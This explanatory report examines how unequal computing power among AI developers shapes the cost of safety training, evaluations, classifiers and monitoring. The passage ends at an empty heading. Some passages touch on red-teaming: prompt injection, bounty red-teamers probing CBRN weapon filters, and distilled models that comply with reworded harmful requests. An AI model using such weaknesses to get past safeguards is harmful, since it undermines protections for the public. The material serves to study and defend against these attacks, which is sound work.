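# Unequal computing power for AI safety work: how developers' resources affect safety training, testing and releases

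## What AI developers use computing power for

The companies and research groups that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do most of their work on specialised chips in data centres. People in the field call the computing power used to train, study and run models "compute". It is the largest expense of Claude's developer, Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

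Making a model safe also takes compute. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test what harm a model could do, monitor it while people use it and look for better ways to do all this. The amount of compute a developer can buy therefore limits its safety work as well as its progress, and this amount varies more than tenfold between developers. Five leading US labs have the most: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI). Developers with less compute have budgets about a tenth of a leading lab's or smaller. They include most Chinese labs, as well as European firms, non-profits and many groups that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

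### Units of compute

The most common unit for the computing equipment available to a developer is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Developers sometimes report their capacity in electrical power instead. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range is wide partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact mix of chips or whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads.

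Other units describe how much work the chips did. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and analysts usually give the size of a training run in FLOP. To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

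Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's model GPT-4o starts at 10²⁵ operations. At 25 percent utilisation, a chip with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second would need about 11 million hours for a run of that size, which would cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu use a range of 15 to 35 percent for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price, so the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million. Most dollar figures for compute that do not come from a company's accounts are similarly uncertain.

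### From experiments to inference

Developers start work on a model long before the final training run that produces the named version. They test ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. The final run starts with pre-training, usually its longest part, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. After release, customers send the model requests. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference.

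Research compute covers everything in this sequence except serving customers, and the final run is a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, while the final runs of the models it released cost around $500 million. The totals are partly projections, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

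A developer some way behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, because others have already found out what works. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude by extracting more than 13 million exchanges. That would fit MiniMax's higher percentage, but Z.ai's percentage does not fit. Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to draw a conclusion.

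Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for a model's final training run. By that definition, GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run accounts for perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the relevant budget, so its cost understates what a developer could afford to spend on safety.

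### Where safety work enters

Safety research is work on new methods for making models safe or for checking whether they are. Most of it falls under experiments, and much of it concerns no particular product. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which nine AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) worked in parallel on a safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings. They used a combined 800 hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, and recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. The $18,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a final training run, but it excludes the cost of building the model that the agents ran on.

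Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. To train a model to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent, for example, a developer can write many such requests, pair them with suitable refusals and train the model on the pairs. Alternatively, it can let the model produce its own answers and reward the refusals, which takes more compute because the model has to write all those answers first. With either method, the developer also has to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about pesticides, or the model will learn to refuse too much.

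Developers and outside bodies also run safety evaluations, before or after release, to test what harm a model could do or how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a hacking exercise called "The Last Ones" that takes a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* (2026), no model the institute tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model was harmless. Developers usually publish their evaluation results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

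Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that run alongside a model while it is in use. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it was monitoring, with large differences between kinds of work. Unlike the other three uses of computing power, safeguards require more of it with every request. Developers of open-weight models largely don't spend computing power this way, and couldn't usefully do so, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter. Any remaining protection has to come from training, testing before release, or whatever the person running the model adds.

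### One pool of chips

These activities can mostly run on the same machines. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The company also states there that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. A safety test on an idle chip would cost little more than electricity, but during a shortage it takes up time the chip could otherwise spend earning money or helping to build the next model.

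Developers change how they divide their computing power over time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI moved in the other direction. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the larger part of its compute went to research in 2024, and the division was roughly even in 2025.

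Gan, an economist, writes the constraint as x + s + i = 1, where x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research (building stronger models), safety research and customers. Gan's scenario assumes a starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. To double the safety share, a lab must take five percentage points from the other two. Taking them from customers reduces service but does not delay new models. If the lab cuts capability research instead, new models arrive later. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a cut from 50 to 45 percent, a tenth of capability research's compute, slows it by about 5 percent.

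Small developers may have little customer traffic to cut back when they want more compute for safety. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and only $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's accounts, so almost any extra compute for safety would have had to come out of research. By contrast, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research in 2025, based on press reports.

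Developers cannot always move computing power from one use to another. Part of the compute that runs a developer's models may belong to a cloud partner such as Microsoft or Amazon, and the developer may then be unable to switch it to research, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Anthropic warns investors that it could end up holding leased equipment poorly suited to its needs. Some chips are also always out of use because they are spares, under repair or in racks not yet switched on.

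### Share and amount

The safety share is the fraction of some total that goes to safety. It is easy to confuse with the absolute amount, but a larger share of a smaller total can be a smaller amount.

If OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai had each given 5 percent of their research compute spending to safety, OpenAI would have spent $250 million, Z.ai about $11 million and MiniMax about $7 million. These amounts are based on Denain and Wu's totals, which cover slightly different twelve-month periods. The 5 percent share is hypothetical, as none of the three companies has published its actual share for the period. At that share, OpenAI would have spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax. MiniMax could not have matched OpenAI's $250 million even by spending its entire research compute budget of $141 million on safety.

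A developer can use a smaller share of its computing power for safety and still increase the total amount it uses for safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025. If OpenAI had halved the share it used for safety that year, it would still have ended the year with about twice as much computing power for safety.

Whether the amount of compute or the share of a developer's total matters more depends on the kind of work. A given hacking test takes 30 million tokens regardless of who runs it, so the amount matters more for testing, and small developers are at a disadvantage. The compute needed for monitoring grows roughly in proportion to the traffic covered, so the share is a fairer measure there. Which measure suits safety research is disputed. In Gan's model, the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that research receives,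 not the amount, so a small lab that gives research a generous share could keep up with a large lab. This assumption is convenient for studying a single lab, but it is hard to believe when comparing two, since some experiments require a large model.

The meaning of a safety share also depends on the total used to calculate it. Anthropic reported a safety share of 6 percent for one week in July 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) specifies that the total was compute for AI research and development. If research and development uses two-thirds of a company's compute, 6 percent of it is 4 percent of all compute. For a company like Z.ai, where research uses nearly all the compute, the two percentages would hardly differ. Safety's share of staff, budget or published papers may well be higher than its share of compute because, as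 Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. A low share of compute is therefore weak evidence that few people work on safety.

### The blurred line between safety and capability

The share of computing power that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety, and much of the work serves two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its developer did not want, and it also makes the model a better product. The same computation produces both results, so it cannot be divided between them. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training or inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Outsiders often cannot separate even the broader categories. Epoch AI groups OpenAI's "training" and "research" spending together because it is unknown how OpenAI distinguishes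 the two.

Definitions of safety compute differ. Anthropic counts alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations as safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three things for labs to measure. In its own count, the company classed compute as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, which would class as capability any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, whatever it does for safety. A project that is mostly about safety but makes the model somewhat more useful would presumably count as safety under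 Anthropic's rule and as capability under Dean and Larsen's.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will track what really improves capabilities. They prefer to err by labelling too much work as capabilities work, because they want a rule that companies cannot dodge by renaming projects. That is sensible for a limit on AI progress, but it makes the remaining work a poor measure of safety work. Some safety work will be counted as capabilities work, and the remainder will include work unrelated to safety, such as narrow product development.

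The sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen made up to illustrate their scheme shows how much a company's reported safety share depends on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. Their imaginary company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for safeguards, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the company treats the "other research" as safety, it can report 4 percent of all compute. It can report 8 percent by adding the safeguards, or about 6 percent by leaving them out and dividing by research compute alone. If it then reclassified a sixteenth of its capability research as safety, on the ground that instruction-following makes models safer, the first figure would double to 8 percent with no change in how the company used its compute.

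## How large the gap in computing power is, and what causes it

The most reliable figures for small developers come from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on press reports of what the two labs paid for cloud computing.

| Developer | Period | Compute spending | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | Press reports |
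| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | Press reports |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $192 million | Listing documents |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $180 million | Listing documents |

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The figures in the table support this if the two Chinese companies kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year. Z.ai would then have spent about $384 million and MiniMax $240 million. Anthropic's spending would be 11 times their total, 18 times Z.ai's and 28 times MiniMax's, while OpenAI's would be 42 times Z.ai's and 68 times MiniMax's.

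These ratios are rough. Z.ai owns some servers, but its figure for research compute includes only what it paid outside suppliers, according to Denain and Wu. Anthropic's total also depends on the definition used. Its infrastructure spending for 2025 was $7.3 billion in leaked accounts, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). But MiniMax would not be within a factor of ten of either lab after any plausible correction.

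Differences among the leading US labs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 615,000. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google also uses its chips for its cloud customers and advertising business. The estimates don't cover smaller developers, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Moonshot AI in China and the US non-profit Ai2.

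Spending gives a rough estimate of how many chips a company could rent. At Denain and Wu's prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, MiniMax's $180 million would rent between 9,000 and 18,000 chips running non-stop for nine months. Z.ai's spending would rent between 15,000 and 29,000 for six months. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese start-up, may be in the same range. Beliūnas (2026) puts its total at 20,000 chips, based on a leaked recording of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Bloomberg had not verified the circulating transcript when Fortune (2026) carried Bloomberg's report in July. If the figure is right and the chips are about as fast as H100s, even xAI had some 30 times as many.

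### Revenue and investment

Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, while MiniMax had $53 million in nine months and Z.ai had $27 million in six. All three spent more than they earned, but the Chinese companies depended far more on investors. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic had about $2 of expenses, MiniMax $6 and Z.ai almost $12.

The US labs' revenue has since grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $81 billion in October (Wall Street Journal figures in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, 2026). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*).

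Fundraising has widened the gap in computing power. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first deal with outside investors, which closed in June. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, so $7 billion would cover about seven weeks of that spending. DeepSeek then suspended talks on a second round, partly because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors.

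The largest labs also plan data centres that cost far more than their current profits could pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on these labs' growth. Lenders are unlikely to be as generous to a small developer without fast-growing revenue. Lack of money probably explains most of the gap for Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, since they are not targets of the US restrictions on chip sales that hold back Chinese companies.

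### Export controls and Chinese chips

The US government restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan named these controls as one reason Chinese start-ups have less compute than their American competitors. He also cited the lower performance and limited supply of Chinese chips, and the start-ups' much poorer access to capital. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, appears to agree about the size of the problem. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors, according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

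A chip can be slower in practice than its peak speed suggests. When Denain and Wu estimated training costs for MiniMax and Z.ai, they assumed that both used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections to other chips. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that exchange intermediate results, so slow connections leave processors idle. Denain and Wu therefore assumed that the chips achieved a smaller share of their peak speed than Epoch AI normally assumes. A fall in that share from 30 to 20 percent makes the same run cost 50 percent more.

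Chinese-made chips can now play a part in large training runs. DeepSeek said it used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4, the model it released in April 2026, although Fortune (2026) notes that Huawei is still trying to match the performance of Nvidia's chips. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that China has plenty of electricity and infrastructure, but that the main bottlenecks are production capacity, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the software developers need to use the chips (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

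Epoch AI mentions that Chinese labs could still get more compute despite the controls, by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Both make it harder to know how much compute the labs have.

### Renting, and customers who use up the supply

Renting does not by itself put a developer at a disadvantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai most of it, but the size of the contracts differs. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly on long-term contracts, and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for the use of an entire xAI data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

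Deals of this size affect everyone else who needs chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. A developer paying the current price from a fixed budget would get about 23 percent fewer hours, and could have to cut experiments, safety tests or other planned work.

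Developers use some of the computing power they rent or buy to serve customers. At the January conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI and other US labs put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute." At Anthropic, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 (see the previous section).

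Lin's description does not fit every small developer. In the periods their accounts cover, running models for customers took 21 percent of compute spending at MiniMax and 5 percent at Z.ai. Qwen belongs to a company with a large cloud business, and Lin said that much of the team's work is closely tied to the cloud's customers. "Delivery" may also include more than running models. For example, phone manufacturers asked the Qwen team for a model between its two smallest sizes, and the team trained one.

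How developers divide their compute between customers and research can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a small developer has 10 units and uses 20 percent for research. The lab then has 50 units for research and the small developer has 2, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in research compute. For Anthropic and Z.ai, the gap narrows instead. Anthropic outspent Z.ai about 18 to 1 on all compute in 2025, but only 11 to 1 on research, again assuming that Z.ai's spending stayed level. The research ratio is more relevant to safety research, safety training and most testing before release, because they use research compute.

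### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the small developer more than it helps the large one. If both become twice as efficient, the gap remains tenfold.

A shortage of chips does encourage invention. Lin said that labs with few chips must tune their algorithms and hardware to each other, while labs with plenty have little incentive to. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which shrinks the memory a model needs for earlier text. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question with one another, so it doesn't need a second model to judge them. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,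 against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, although it calls the second number a guess.

Epoch AI thinks large labs may also have an advantage in invention. They can test whether an idea still works at scale, and some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. They also pay better. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

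Copying has worked before. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. On one measure of accuracy, the copy scored about 80 percent, compared with 90 for the original.

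But copying takes time, and the leading developers keep advancing. Even a developer that immediately understood a new method might need three months for a training run. Large labs can also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent share for final runs is inflated by its Hailuo video models. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers the share to about 12 percent, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not also subtract Hailuo's experiments from the total.

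Distillation is the only one of the three that Epoch AI expects to clearly favour small developers. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the work of finding good answers, and the weaker model can learn from the results. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3 percent, but 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens.

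Distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on mathematics, but only several-fold on science questions. The evidence of savings is weaker for broad ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of how Ai2 built it. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere, that leading developers can withhold their strongest models, and that a small developer will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

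It tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. That seems reasonable, but tenfold is a low estimate of the starting gap for the companies whose accounts are public. If distillation made MiniMax's compute three times as effective, OpenAI's 68-fold lead in spending would still be equivalent to about 23-fold.

### Whether these methods save compute on safety

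Epoch AI's analysis is about capability. The three methods can also save compute on safety work, but unevenly.

More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for most safety work. A reinforcement learning method that requires less computation also requires less when the reward is for refusing a harmful request, and a model that uses less computation per token needs less for a test of 30 million tokens. Copying published methods helps mainly with safety research, because a developer can adopt a training method without repeating the failed experiments behind it. The developer still has to check that the method worked on its own model.

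Distillation could pass on some safe behaviour if the training examples include refusals. Whether they do depends on what the developer asked the stronger model. A developer who collects millions of answers to programming questions will get very few refusals of requests for help with weapons. Even if the developer collects refusals deliberately, Epoch AI's warning about narrow skills probably applies, and the new model may refuse requests similar to those in its training data but comply when someone words them differently.

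None of the methods removes the need to test the new model, and testing may take a larger share of a smaller budget. Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million, which adds about 3 percent to the cost of a model developed for $30 million. If distillation cuts the development cost to $10 million and the model is equally capable, the same tests add 10 percent. This matters because developers with little compute are not far behind in some dangerous skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai therefore has reason to run, on a much smaller budget, hacking tests about as demanding as those a leading lab needed half a year before.

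### Whether the gap is growing

In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap between US and Chinese labs had not changed much. The gap in compute for final training runs had grown, though not dramatically, and Chinese models had stayed roughly the same distance behind US ones. Epoch AI thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and might widen, because US companies were building enormous data centres while Chinese companies faced export controls and a shortage of domestic chips. It was less certain about later years, since China may catch up in making chips.

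Later figures for the US labs suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To match Anthropic's growth rate, MiniMax would have to raise its spending from about $240 million in 2025 to almost $1 billion in 2026 and nearly $4 billion in 2027. DeepSeek's $7 billion shows that a Chinese start-up can raise such sums, but export controls make it harder to spend them on chips.

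The US labs may also take a growing share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years. The trend could slow if investors lose interest. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its most recent funding round but raised $11 billion, according to Understanding AI.

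No comparable data series shows how fast Chinese developers' total compute is growing. MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents cover only part of 2025, and neither company is among China's technology giants. As with Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of Alibaba's, ByteDance's or Tencent's compute goes to its AI lab, because the company's chips may also serve cloud customers or recommendation systems. Counting the chips in China would also miss any that these companies rent abroad.

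Lin estimated that US compute is 10 to 100 times "ours," which could mean Alibaba's or China's. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. If the US share is about 70 percent and Lin meant China, China has 0.7 to 7 percent of the world's total. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating how much compute Chinese developers could spare for safety.

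## What safety training and testing cost

The computing power a developer needs for safety depends on the kind of work. Some costs are about the same for any developer with a capable model, while others rise with the size of the model or the number of customers. For several kinds of safety work, people's time costs more than the computing power.

### Safety training and retraining

The last round of safety training can take very little computation. As a rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10¹⁸ operations. At 25 percent utilisation, that is a little over one hour on an H100 chip, which costs about $2.

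The figure of 2,400 examples is realistic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had an AI agent assemble about that many to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. On an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, the trained model closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the released model closed 72 percent. Older published recipes used far more data. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

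Anthropic describes the agent's solution as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. This figure overstates the possible saving, because the agent chose its data based on results from the same kind of audit, and the production procedure has to address many more than ten problems.

Most of the cost comes from finding out what to train on. The agent tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and each one required training and an audit. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model with human feedback at roughly $10,000 to $100,000. That covers helpfulness as well as safety, so safety training alone should cost less.

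When a model fails a safety test, the developer has to find the cause, make new examples and train again. It also has to repeat tests the model had already passed, since fixing one fault can make another worse. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which agents fixed one fault at a time in small models, the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. A developer that retrains three times may therefore pay for its whole set of tests four times.

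### Automated tests

Simple automated tests are cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely when they help with everyday tasks, estimates that about 1,000 attempts cost $50 to $500 per model. Some of these estimates look too low. At the prices and token counts the paper lists, testing Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $1,050, not $500. Even $1,050 is a small expense for any company that trains its own models.

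Tests in which an agent works through a long task cost more, because the model reads and writes many more tokens. Most published prices are for capability tests, but a safety test of the same length would cost about the same. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. The team skipped one combination of model and benchmark that it expected to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single run of one programming benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Developers may need dozens of runs while they work on a model.

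No model has solved the hacking exercise "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attempt of that length would cost at most $300 at GPT-5's 2025 price of $10 per million output tokens, or $2,250 at Claude Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million. A developer testing its own model pays for chips instead of these retail prices.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a post on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says the cost of evaluation has reached a level that "changes who can do it". Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts. That amount could be a serious obstacle for a university group, but it is about 0.02 percent of what MiniMax spent on compute in nine months. Even running 20 tests at $2,000 each on 12 versions of a model would cost only $480,000.

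A test's design can affect its cost as much as its length does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent spent $25 building a simple app and submitting it to Apple's App Store, then about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. EarlyEval saves tokens by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early. This is riskier for safety tests than for leaderboards, because a model may show a dangerous skill only after a very long attempt.

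Using only one benchmark for each danger would also save money, but a developer that trains its model until it passes a single test may have fixed very little. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text that the model reads. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, they closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, their method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

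### Tests that need people

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and skilled people still do much of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past Anthropic's newest filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, that time would cost about $260,000. The actual cost may differ, because the red-teamers worked under a bounty scheme.

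Anthropic had paid for this kind of testing before, when red-teamers spent thousands of hours on a prototype of its first filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues then tested four systems, on which red-teamers made nearly 1.7 million attempts in total. It is also hard to know when to stop testing. For one of the four systems, nobody in the bounty scheme found an attack that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

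Trials with novices take even more organisation. To test whether a model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, a developer could give one group access to the model and limit a comparison group to the internet. Running the model would cost little, and most of the money would go on recruiting and supervising participants, laboratory space and experts to judge the results. Such a trial can easily take longer than the time between two model versions, so developers are likely to use old results for new versions.

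### Safeguards

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, models that judge whether a conversation is harmful. The first generation increased compute costs by 23.7 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The current generation adds roughly 1 percent when applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. Cunningham and colleagues compared the computing cost and robustness of four designs:

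| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (older design) | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.005 |

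Most of the saving comes from checking nearly all traffic with a method that takes very little computation. In the last design, this method is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passed around 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

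The 1 percent figure may be too low for a small developer, because Claude Opus 4.0 is a large, expensive model. The same filters would add about 5 percent to the cost of running a model that is a fifth as expensive to run. A smaller classifier would be cheaper but might miss more attacks.

Covering more dangers also takes more compute. Anthropic's 1 percent figure is for one set of weapons-related topics. OpenAI says that safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy to judge content, took as much as 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI estimates its newer monitoring at about 20 percent of the inference compute monitored.

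The cost of filters grows with use, so companies with many customers have the most to gain from cheaper ones. If the filters had covered all of Anthropic's $2.7 billion of inference in 2025, a 23.7 percent overhead would have cost about $640 million and a 1 percent overhead $27 million. The same overheads would have cost Z.ai about $2.1 million and $90,000 on its $9 million of inference in six months.

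Before any customer uses a filter, its developer has to pay to write rules, generate examples, train the classifier and have people attack it. A small developer can avoid part of this by using gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight safety model. Its 20-billion-parameter version did at least as well as the 120-billion-parameter one on two content moderation tests. But OpenAI warns that the model can take a lot of time and compute to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

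### Safety research on strong models

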